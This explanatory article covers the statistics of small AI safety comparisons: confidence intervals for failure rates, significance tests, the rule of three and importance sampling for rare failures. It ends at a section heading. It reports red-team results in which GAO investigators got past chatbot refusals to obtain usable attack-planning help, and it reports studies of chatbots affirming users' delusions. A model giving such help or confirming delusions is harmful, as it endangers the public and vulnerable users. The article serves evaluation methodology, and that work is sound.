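# Comparing the safety of language models with few test runs: what the numbers support and how to report them

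## What a small comparison consists of and what is claimed from it

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests and to treat others with care, but the training doesn't always work. Companies, government bodies, university researchers and journalists therefore test models in trial situations and count how often each one does something it should not. A safety comparison puts these counts side by side for two or more models.

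Many published comparisons are small. Long conversations take time to run and read, and expert readers cost money, so a tester may end up with a few dozen conversations per model, or only one. A small comparison can still be useful, but how useful depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, which can range from "this model can do this" to "this company is safer than that one".

### One test from start to finish

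A tester might want to know whether chatbots confirm the beliefs of people who are losing touch with reality. She begins with a scenario, which is one situation to put to a model. In this one, a man who has barely slept for weeks has come to think that radio presenters are talking about him. She writes his messages in advance, perhaps twelve of them, and sends them one at a time to the target model, which is the model she is testing. One complete conversation is a run. This run is a scripted conversation, because the man's messages are the same for every model, whatever it replies. Tests of agents have the same parts, with a task in place of the troubled user and one attempt at the task as the run.

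The description of the target model should include how it was accessed and when it was tested. People can use the same model through a company's chat website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters, or through an API, the connection that outside programmers use. A result for one may not hold for the other. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit from Princeton, covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both forms. The date matters because companies change their models over time.

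Each run leaves a transcript. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads it and decides whether a failure occurred, meaning the unwanted behaviour as the tester defined it before the test. She might define a failure as the model affirming as fact, at any point in the conversation, that the presenters are talking about the man. A reply such as "that sounds frightening" would then not be a failure. Under a looser definition, such as "the model does not challenge the belief", the same reply could be one, and the count would go up with no change in the model. Researchers at the City University of New York (CUNY) and King's College London, whose study 404 Media covered in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, defined failures for each scenario, such as returning a user's romantic feelings.

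The last step is to divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Suppose the tester runs two models through the same 40 scripted conversations, and model A fails in 3 runs and model B in 9. The observed failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%, for A and 9/40, or 22.5%, for B. The models and counts are invented, but numbers of this size are very common.

### Why a repeat would give other counts

If the tester ran everything again the next day, she would probably not get 3 and 9.

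One reason is that language models usually generate text by random draws. At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so a small difference in the first reply can grow, and by the twelfth message two runs of the same script may read quite differently. Suppose model A would affirm the sleepless man's belief in one run out of five. A single run would show either a failure or a clean conversation, and neither result would indicate a failure rate of one in five.

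The other reason is the choice of scenarios. The tester's 40 conversations are only a few of the many she could have written. Another tester would have written about neighbours or a secret mission, and a model that handled the radio presenters well would have failed on some of those stories.

It is easy to work out how much the counts would move. Treat the 40 runs as independent, as if each came from a scenario of its own, and suppose that A really does fail in exactly 7.5% of such runs. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes counts of heads in coin tosses:

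P(k failures in n runs) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance of failure in one run, n is the number of runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. For A, with p = 0.075 and n = 40, exactly 3 failures occur in only 23% of repeats, and between 1 and 5 occur in 88%. In about 4% of repeats A does not fail at all, and the tester could report a perfect score. For B, with p = 0.225, the count falls between 5 and 13 in 91% of repeats. A second tester could well find 5 failures for A and 6 for B, or 1 for A and 12 for B, even if neither model had changed.

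The failure rate is the share of runs that would fail if someone repeated the same test forever, so nobody can observe it. The share of failures in the actual runs estimates this rate, and sampling error is the part of the difference between the two that is due to chance. Sampling error doesn't include errors caused by a judge that misreads transcripts or by scenarios that are all of one unusual kind, and more runs won't correct those.

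A confidence interval is a range that shows how much uncertainty chance adds to a result. The method that computes it from the data has to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For A's 3 failures in 40, one standard method (the exact binomial interval) gives 1.6% to 20.4%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, so saying that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing A's failure rate is not quite right, though the mistake is common and rarely does much harm. The width of the range matters more, because it means the data are compatible with a model that fails once in sixty runs and with one that fails once in five.

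The p-value addresses a different worry, that A and B may not differ at all. If it made no difference which model was answering, the comparison would amount to writing the 80 results on cards, 12 marked "failure" and 68 marked "clean", then shuffling them and dealing 40 to each model. About 11% of deals would split the failures as unevenly as 3 and 9, or more so, in either direction. That 11% is the p-value. By a common convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so this difference is not significant.

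The calculation behind the p-value of 11% assumes that the models are equal, so the p-value is not the probability that they are. Missing the 5% threshold also doesn't show that A and B are equally safe. The best single guess from these data is still that B fails 15 percentage points more often, although luck alone could plausibly produce a difference that large.

### Five claims, from the least demanding to the most

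People draw at least five different conclusions from tests like this one:

1. The behaviour can occur in this model.
2. It occurs at about this rate.
3. Model A fails less often than model B.
4. These models rank in this order.
5. This developer's models are safer.

A single failure is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, however many clean runs surround it. The transcript has to be genuine, the judge has to be right, and the unwanted content has to come from the model and not from the person testing it. The invented tester has shown that the behaviour can occur in both of her models. Forty clean runs would be poor evidence that it cannot occur, because a model with a failure rate of 2% gets through 40 independent runs without a failure about 45% of the time.

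To measure a failure rate, the tester has to count every run, including the uneventful ones, and decide in advance when a run ends and when the testing stops. If she keeps going until the first failure and then reports "one failure in six runs", she has not measured a rate in the ordinary way. She also has to say what kind of run the rate describes. If she chose her 40 stories because they looked hard, then 7.5% estimates the failure rate on hard stories, and the rate in everyday conversations may be far lower. For model A, the interval around "about 7.5%" runs from 2% to 20%, which rules out "A fails half the time" but is too wide for much planning.

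To say that A fails less often than B, the tester needs to measure both failure rates on the same scenarios, with the same number of tries, over the same period, and with one judge applying one definition. The difference also has to be larger than chance readily produces. If the scenarios are unusually hard, both models fail more often, and neither rate means much outside the test. The comparison may still correctly show which model fails less often, but it may not if the scenarios happen to hit a particular weakness of one model. If A fails 3 times and B fails 9 times, the tester should report the result as a hint that A is better.

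The problem grows when a report ranks several models. Four models form 6 pairs and can be ranked in 24 orders, while five form 10 pairs and can be ranked in 120. A full ranking needs evidence that each model differs from the next, and the differences between neighbours are usually the smallest in the data. Sorting the results also produces a ranking when the models are equally safe. If five identical models each had a 15% chance of failing each run, and each went through 40 runs, the best and worst would still differ by about five failures on average. Often the data support only tiers, which are groups of models whose internal order is unresolved.

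A claim about a developer covers models that the tester did not try, including ones that do not exist yet, and usually behaviours that she did not test. If she tested one model from each company, her sample of each company's models has size one, however many conversations she held with that model. In the CUNY and King's College results, as 404 Media reported them, one OpenAI model (GPT-4o) was among the riskiest of five and another (GPT-5.2) was among the safest. Someone who tested only one of them would have judged the company risky or safe depending on which she picked. The tester also has to define "safer", because a company's models could be better with delusional users and worse with requests for help with weapons, and counting failures does not show how to weigh the two.

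### The GAO's four tests

A recent result from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, supports the claim that a behaviour can occur and very little beyond it. The report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October 2026 and was released to the public on 18 November. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get help with planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used two scenarios, each on two of the platforms. One was an attack with an explosive device, meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid, meant to cause economic harm.

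Kevin Walsh, who explained the work for GAO in a video interview, says in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that there were two tests per scenario and four in total, one for each model. The investigators assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and did not tell the developers that a test was under way.

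Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to supply information that someone could use in an attack. In every case, the investigators first triggered safeguards, such as refusals, and then got around them. GAO keeps the prompts and methods secret.

This is strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, mostly because of how the investigators judged the transcripts. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found it viable, rather than simply deciding that a transcript looked dangerous. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions flaws in the plans, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. Neither flaws of this sort nor refusals elsewhere in the same test undo the finding, because it does not claim that the safeguards always fail.

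There are two doubts about what the tests proved possible. MeriTalk reports that the investigators put the plans together from the platforms' replies, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from where. GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided usable information. That reply doesn't establish how much of a finished plan came from the chatbot. Anthropic objected that there was no baseline showing how far a person would get without a chatbot. GAO itself states that the information was not new and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. But according to IBTimes UK, GAO also told the companies that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of the work, so the time saving is plausible but is not a result of these tests.

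Four failures in four tests give a little evidence that the platforms' average failure rate under this kind of testing was not low. If the average were 50%, the chance that all four would fail in one test each would be at most 1 in 16, about 6%, and it would reach that figure only if all four rates were equal. This evidence applies only to testing by skilled investigators with hours to spend on each platform, and to versions of the products from one spring. The calculation also assumes that the four tests were independent, which is doubtful if the investigators learned from one platform what to try on the next.

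The tests give no basis for ranking the four companies, because the main result was the same for every platform. FedScoop notes that three of the four platforms suggested a time for the attack, but this doesn't show that the fourth is more cautious. It had only one run and might have suggested a time in another.

A single run per platform can also hide large differences. If one platform failed in half of such tests and another in nine out of ten, and each were tested once, both would fail 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9) and look identical.

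Using two scenarios weakens the comparison further. If a platform that faced the explosives scenario behaves differently from one that faced the grid scenario, the cause may be the platform or the scenario, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Random assignment prevents investigators from giving a favoured platform the easier scenario, knowingly or not, but it does not make the scenarios equally hard, and two platforms per scenario are too few for differences to average out. Within each scenario, the two platforms produced the same main result.

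Readers could not tell which company ranked where anyway, because GAO labels the platforms A to D and does not disclose which is which. These letters are unrelated to the invented models A and B. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were a snapshot of one period, that there were too few of them to reach statistical significance, and that nobody should use them to compare the platforms.

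The companies' responses also show that results depend on what is counted. Representatives of one company went through more than 300 prompts with GAO and classed roughly a third of the outcomes as harmless answers, a third as refusals, and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said in FedScoop's report that this was almost showing off the safeguards, but that the investigators had still got the information they were after. The company was counting replies to prompts while Walsh was counting tests, so both descriptions can be true.

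OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. The failure rate is just under 1% if we count responses, but 100% if we count tests, because there was only one test and it failed. The test is the natural unit for someone worried about an attacker with a few hours to spare, since that attacker needs only a few bad replies. The share of bad replies depends heavily on how many harmless questions the investigators asked, and they could have roughly halved it by asking twice as many.

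OpenAI also sent the old requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. The result is encouraging, but this replay was easier to pass than the original test. In spring, the investigators could react when a model refused, whereas the replay sent messages they had chosen while testing a different model. IBTimes UK also notes that OpenAI did this assessment itself and that the GAO report contains no independent check of it.

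### How large published comparisons are

The GAO tests are among the smaller comparisons, but others that have drawn attention also use fewer separate situations than a reader might expect from their lists of famous models.

| Comparison | Target models | Scenarios | Extent of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert attack-planning tests (GAO) | 4 platforms | 2, with two platforms on each | 1 test per platform, each under 12 hours |
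| CUNY and King's College study of delusional users (404 Media) | 5 models | Several, all with 1 invented user | 3 stages: at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 |
| Princeton audit of delusional conversations (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Conversations with users who voice delusions | Both models in chat and API form, making 4 combinations |

The numbers in the last column count different things, so it would be a mistake to compare them as sizes on one scale. All the text in a conversation of 116 turns follows from one opening and one invented person, so the conversation is much closer to one observation than to 116. Four combinations of model and interface are four things to compare, and each needs its own runs. Totals from bigger projects need the same care. These projects include the chatbot investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and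 CNN, the cyber runs of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the pilot of Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one model test another. A total in the hundreds may come from running many situations once each or a few situations many times, and the second kind of total supports much less than readers might expect from its size.

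## Putting an interval around one model's failure rate

Even if model A's 40 runs are 40 separate situations, each tried once, the true failure rate could differ from the 7.5% the tester observed. Her estimate of how far depends on the formula she uses. The formula most people learn first puts the lower end of A's interval below zero.

### The textbook interval

To derive it, score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean conversation. The observed share, written p̂, is the average of these scores. If p is the true failure rate, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically falls from the true rate:

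SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the textbook puts the observed share in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For model A, the standard error is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 40), or about 4.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.2 points, so the interval runs from −0.7% to 15.7%.

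A failure rate can't be negative, but the textbook interval extends below zero. Cutting it off at zero would not fix the upper end, which is too low. When failures are rare, a symmetric interval leaves out rates well above the observed share that are still compatible with the data. A model that fails in 17% of runs would show 3 or fewer failures in about 7% of such tests, so 3 failures hardly rule out a 17% rate, yet the textbook interval excludes it.

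The formula doesn't work when there are no failures. If p̂ is 0, the standard error is also 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 40 conversations without a failure could prove that the model never fails.

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. For a model that really fails in 7.5% of runs, the textbook interval contains the true rate only when the test shows between 2 and 7 failures. That happens in only 80% of tests, so the interval misses one time in five instead of one time in twenty. Nearly all the misses occur when the model happens to fail once or not at all. The whole interval then lies below the true rate, which is the worse direction of error in a safety test.

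### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell curve but does not put p̂ in place of p. It consists of every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n ), where z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

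[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For model A, z²/n is 3.84/40, or 0.096. The middle of the interval is (0.075 + 0.048)/1.096, or 11.2%, and the half-width is 8.6 points, so the interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. For model B, which had 9 failures, the interval runs from 12.3% to 37.5%. Each middle is higher than the observed share because the formula pulls it towards 50%, about as strongly as adding two failures and two clean runs to the data would. As a result, the interval always has some width and never extends below 0% or above 100%.

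The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is the exact binomial interval that gave 1.6% to 20.4% for model A earlier. It does without the bell curve and works directly with the binomial distribution. For k failures in n runs, its two ends are the rates that satisfy these conditions:

P(k or more failures in n runs, if the rate is p_low) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer failures in n runs, if the rate is p_high) = 2.5%

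If A's true rate were 1.6%, a test would produce 3 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 20.4%, a test would produce 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Software computes both ends of the interval from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The lower end, p_low, is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper end, p_high, is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

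The Bayesian interval gives the range where the failure rate probably lies given this test, which is what most readers want to know. Computing it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The usual neutral prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the probability of observing k failures in n runs gives a curve proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). This curve, the posterior, shows how plausible each rate is after the test. For model A it is Beta(4, 38), and its middle 95% runs from 2.7% to 19.9%.

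If the tester accepts the prior, she can say there is a 95% chance that A's failure rate is in that range, which she can't say of the other intervals. She can also use the same curve to find other probabilities, such as the roughly 40% chance that A's failure rate is above 10%.

The prior can also change the interval as if there had been more test runs. Suppose A's developer argues that modern models rarely fail and proposes the prior Beta(1, 19), which has an average of 5%. The interval then becomes 1.9% to 14.1%, the same as the neutral prior would give for 3 failures in 58 runs. The developer's prior therefore has the same effect as adding 18 runs without a failure. This may be reasonable if earlier tests support it, but readers need to know about it.

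| Method | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (model A) | 9 of 40 (model B) | Coverage for 40 runs if the true rate is 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 9.6% to 35.4% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 12.3% to 37.5% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 10.8% to 38.5% | 99% |
| Bayesian, neutral prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 2.7% to 19.9% | 12.4% to 37.6% | 97% |

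The last three rows barely differ. Replacing the textbook formula matters much more than choosing among the alternatives.

### The dispute over the textbook formula

Published advice conflicts on how to compute an interval around a language model's failure rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the central limit theorem to compute a standard error, then extending the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was objecting to the worse habit of printing scores without error bars and putting the highest in bold. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical set, so the score is an estimate with a measurable error.

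Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem) that the recommended intervals are too narrow for small tests. They simulated tests with known true success rates so they could count how often an interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 success rates at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times with new random numbers. The results also apply to failure rates, since a failure rate is 100% minus the success rate.

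With 100 questions, the textbook's 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Smaller tests did worse. When true rates are evenly spread, as in this design, every possible number of correct answers is equally likely. With 3 questions, two of the four possible counts (none right and all right) produce an interval of zero width, so coverage can't exceed 50%. With 10 questions, two of the eleven possible counts do, so coverage is at most 82%.

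Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. To compute one, you draw many new data sets from the original and measure how much their averages vary. If all 40 runs are clean, every new data set is also 40 clean runs, so the averages don't vary and the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

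Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real data. On a test of 20 questions about using software tools, the textbook intervals for some models had zero width or extended outside the possible range of 0% to 100%.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller states that the theorem applies to tests with many questions, and the smallest test in the paper's opening example has 164. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes the same advice for general readers, describes tests that often have hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook formula for thousands of questions, but their advice is the one to follow for a safety test with 40 runs.

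The textbook formula does worse on safety tests than the figure of 92.5% suggests. That figure is an average over failure rates from 0% to 100%, and the formula does badly near the ends of this range, where a well-trained model's rate usually lies. A larger test doesn't necessarily help. If a model fails in 1% of runs, the coverage of the textbook interval with 300 runs is again only about 80%. The expected number of failures is 3, just as it is for 40 runs at 7.5%, and a count that small doesn't follow a bell curve, however many runs there are. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a test size above which the formula becomes safe, and no single number would work, because the size needed depends on the failure rate.

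Their preferred methods also have weaknesses. If a model's true rate is 0.4%, a test of 40 runs will occasionally show one failure. The Wilson interval for 1 of 40 starts just above 0.4%, so its coverage at that rate is only 85%. These misses make the model look worse than it is, which is the less dangerous error. The neutral Bayesian interval has the same problem at this rate, but the Clopper-Pearson interval does not. In an earlier version of the paper, Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models whose true rates clustered in a narrow band, for example around one in six. The neutral prior then made the Bayesian intervals too wide in very small tests, though this problem shrank fairly quickly as the tests grew.

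For most reports of one model's failure rate, the Wilson interval is a good default because anyone can check it with a calculator. Clopper-Pearson is better when the tester is making a promise, such as "the failure rate is below 10%", or when the test found one failure or none. The Bayesian interval suits a tester who needs the probability of a particular rate, or who plans to build a more complicated model of the data, as long as she states her prior. She should pick the method before she sees the results, so that she can't try all three and report the one she likes best. All these formulas treat the runs as independent. For questions that come in related groups, Miller recommends a correction called clustered standard errors.

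### What a clean test rules out

Model A failed 3 times, but a small safety test often produces no failures. Testers then report that "no harmful behaviour was observed". An upper limit on the failure rate is more useful and takes only a few lines to derive.

If the failure rate is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

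(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The equation therefore becomes −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For 40 runs, the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact calculation gives 7.2%. A model that fails in one conversation out of fourteen would still complete 40 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

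The table of intervals gave an upper limit of 8.8% for 0 of 40 because the Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which makes sense when the lower limit can only be zero. Either number is fine if the report identifies which one it uses.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
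| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single run gives almost no information about a model's failure rate, whether the model passes or fails. In the GAO tests, each platform failed its only test, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for its failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Testers can also use the rule to plan how many runs they need. To show that a model fails less than once in a hundred runs, they need about 300 runs without a failure. Like the observed rate, the limit applies only to the kind of scenarios the testers chose.

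### How far a clean test should move belief

An upper limit separates the failure rates that the test has ruled out from those it hasn't, but it doesn't show how much the result should reassure someone who suspected a problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much by comparing the hypothesis that the model fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate, which Kaur treats as acceptable. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke a model's failures.)

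A clean test is possible under both hypotheses but more likely under the lower rate. Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [ (1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate) ]ⁿ

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ, where the odds are the probability of the worrying hypothesis divided by the probability of the acceptable one. If Λ is close to 1, the test hardly changes the odds.

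Kaur applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public collection called AdvBench. If the worrying rate is 1% and the model never fails, Λ is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.07. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of about 7%. In Kaur's units, this is 3.78 bits of evidence, each of which halves the odds. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is quite convincing evidence against that rate.

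If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same clean result gives a Λ of 0.77, or 0.375 bits. The person who started at 50% should lower that probability to about 44%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass the whole test 59.4% of the time, so passing is weak evidence about whether the model has that rate.

| Worrying rate, compared with half that rate | Chance that a model with the worrying rate passes 520 prompts | Odds after a clean test are multiplied by | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
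|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The number of prompts needed grows about tenfold each time the worrying rate falls tenfold. It also depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator needs to cut those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a worrying rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

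By the same formula, 40 runs without a failure cut the odds of a 10% failure rate, compared with 5%, by a factor of almost nine. They cut the odds of a 1% rate, compared with 0.5%, by a factor of only about 1.2, which is hardly worth reporting. A small test with no failures can therefore be good evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

Kaur also compares a clean test with one that shows exactly one failure. When the worrying rate is 1%, both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. Kaur finds that the clean test provides 1.4 times as much of this evidence, which doesn't mean that a clean test outweighs a failure. When the worrying rate is 0.1%, a clean test still supports the lower rate, but a single failure supports the worrying rate. That failure multiplies the odds of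 the worrying rate by 1.54, a larger change than a clean test produces.

These figures are derived from harm rates that Kaur assumes, not from test results. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary. The result also depends on which rate is considered acceptable. If the alternative to 0.1% were a model that never fails, Λ would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

The most doubtful assumption is that the prompts are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to pass or fail together, which makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate and therefore less informative. Kaur acknowledges this and extends the formula to adaptive tests, counting an auditor's whole attempt as one trial.

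### Estimating failures that are too rare to wait for

A failure rate of one in ten thousand may still matter for a chatbot that answers millions of people. Ordinary testing would rarely detect it, since 500 runs at that rate produce no failures 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, an established method for rare events, to estimate such rates.

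They make an altered version of the target model that gives harmful replies much more often, collect replies from it, and then correct for having used the wrong model. Each harmful reply counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [ P_original(reply) / P_altered(reply) ] × h(reply)

Here k is the number of replies, and h is 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 10, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times less likely under the original. About 50 of 500 replies sampled from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so they total about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate.

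The correction works on average for any altered model that can produce every reply the original can. The altered model generates a given reply with probability P_altered, and the weight divides by that probability, so P_altered cancels out and the original's probability remains. The estimate may still be very noisy if the altered model mostly fails in ways the original never would, because nearly all the weights are then close to zero and a few replies with larger weights determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a version that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original.

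They tried the method on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the 313 harmful requests in the public StrongREJECT set. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 ordinary replies to each request from each model. Estimates from 1,000 weighted replies generally agreed with those from the larger sample. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and can estimate rates of around one in ten thousand from 500 replies.

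The agreement is least informative for the rarest failures, which the method is meant for. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary replies contains one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are unreliable at very low rates, and left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison.

When each model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. These last two percentages are shares of requests that can produce a failure, not failure rates. Still, they show that two models can look identical when tested with one reply per request and differ clearly when tested with thousands.

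Importance sampling also estimates the rate for one exact request, and rewording the request can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to trick the tested model, yet some estimates changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who wants a model's overall failure rate therefore still needs many different scenarios, however precisely she can measure each one. The experiments also covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The paper gives a formula for conversations of several turns, like the one with the sleepless man, but does not test it.

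The method requires access to the model's internals for two reasons. Angell and colleagues create the altered version by changing the model's internal computations while it runs, which requires the parameters. Calculating each reply's weight also requires the probability of the complete reply under both versions, and a chat website shows only the text. A developer could use this method on its own model. Someone who tests ChatGPT or Claude from outside has to rely on ordinary runs and, by the rule of three, would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in ten thousand.

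## Testing a difference between two models and choosing the number of runs

The intervals for model A (2.6% to 19.9%) and model B (12.3% to 37.5%) describe each model separately. To find out whether B really fails more often, the tester needs a calculation that uses both results. For the same 80 conversations, the p-value can range from 3% to 15%, depending on which test the tester chooses and whether the two models failed on the same scripts.

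### Fisher's exact test by hand

The card shuffle that gave the p-value of 11% is known as Fisher's exact test. If the model makes no difference, every choice of 12 runs out of 80 is equally likely to contain the failures, so the probability that A gets k of them is

P(k) = C(40, k) × C(40, 12 − k) / C(80, 12)

The denominator is about 60,247 billion. The numerator counts the choices that give k failures to A and the rest to B.

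| Failures for A and B | Number of choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 2,702 billion | 4.48% |
| 2 and 10 | 661 billion | 1.10% |
| 1 and 11 | 92 billion | 0.15% |
| 0 and 12 | 6 billion | 0.01% |
| Total | 3,461 billion | 5.74% |

A two-sided test also counts splits that are just as uneven but with A failing more often. Because both models had 40 runs, this doubles the total to 11.49%, which is the p-value of about 11%. If one of A's failures had gone to B instead, making the split 2 and 10, the p-value would have been 2.5% and the tester could have reported a significant difference. Since moving one failure changes the result, neither result deserves much weight.

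Fisher's test is also conservative, meaning that it gives fewer false alarms than the 5% threshold allows. The counts are whole numbers, so the p-value can take only certain values, and usually none of them is close to 5%. If two models both fail in 15% of runs, a comparison with 40 runs each yields a p-value below 5% only 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found the test conservative in simulations, where intervals based on it were too wide for small samples. For the invented data, a test based on the bell curve gives a p-value of 6%, which is closer to the threshold than Fisher's result but still above it.

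### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. For that the tester needs an interval around the observed difference, which is 22.5 − 7.5 = 15 percentage points. The statistician Robert Newcombe proposed a method in 1998 that builds this interval from the two Wilson intervals. Write l and u for the lower and upper ends of each model's interval:

lower end = (p̂_B − p̂_A) − √( (p̂_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p̂_A)² )

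upper end = (p̂_B − p̂_A) + √( (u_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − l_A)² )

The difference is smallest when B's true rate is near the bottom of its interval and A's is near the top, so the lower end uses those two distances. Simply adding them would be too pessimistic, because chance rarely pushes both estimates to their extremes at once. The formula therefore squares them, adds the squares and takes the root. In percentage points:

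15 − √(10.2² + 12.4²) = 15 − 16.0 = −1.0

15 + √(15.0² + 4.9²) = 15 + 15.8 = 30.8

B failed three times as often as A, but the data are equally compatible with no difference in failure rate and with a very large difference of 30 points.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in language models' decisions, uses an even simpler method called the Agresti-Caffo interval. It adds one failure and one clean run to each model's results and then applies the textbook formula. For A and B, it gives an interval of −1.4 to 29.9 points. The unadjusted textbook interval has the same fault for a difference as for a single rate. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it contained the true difference too rarely when tests were small.

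### Why comparing the two intervals by eye is a poor test

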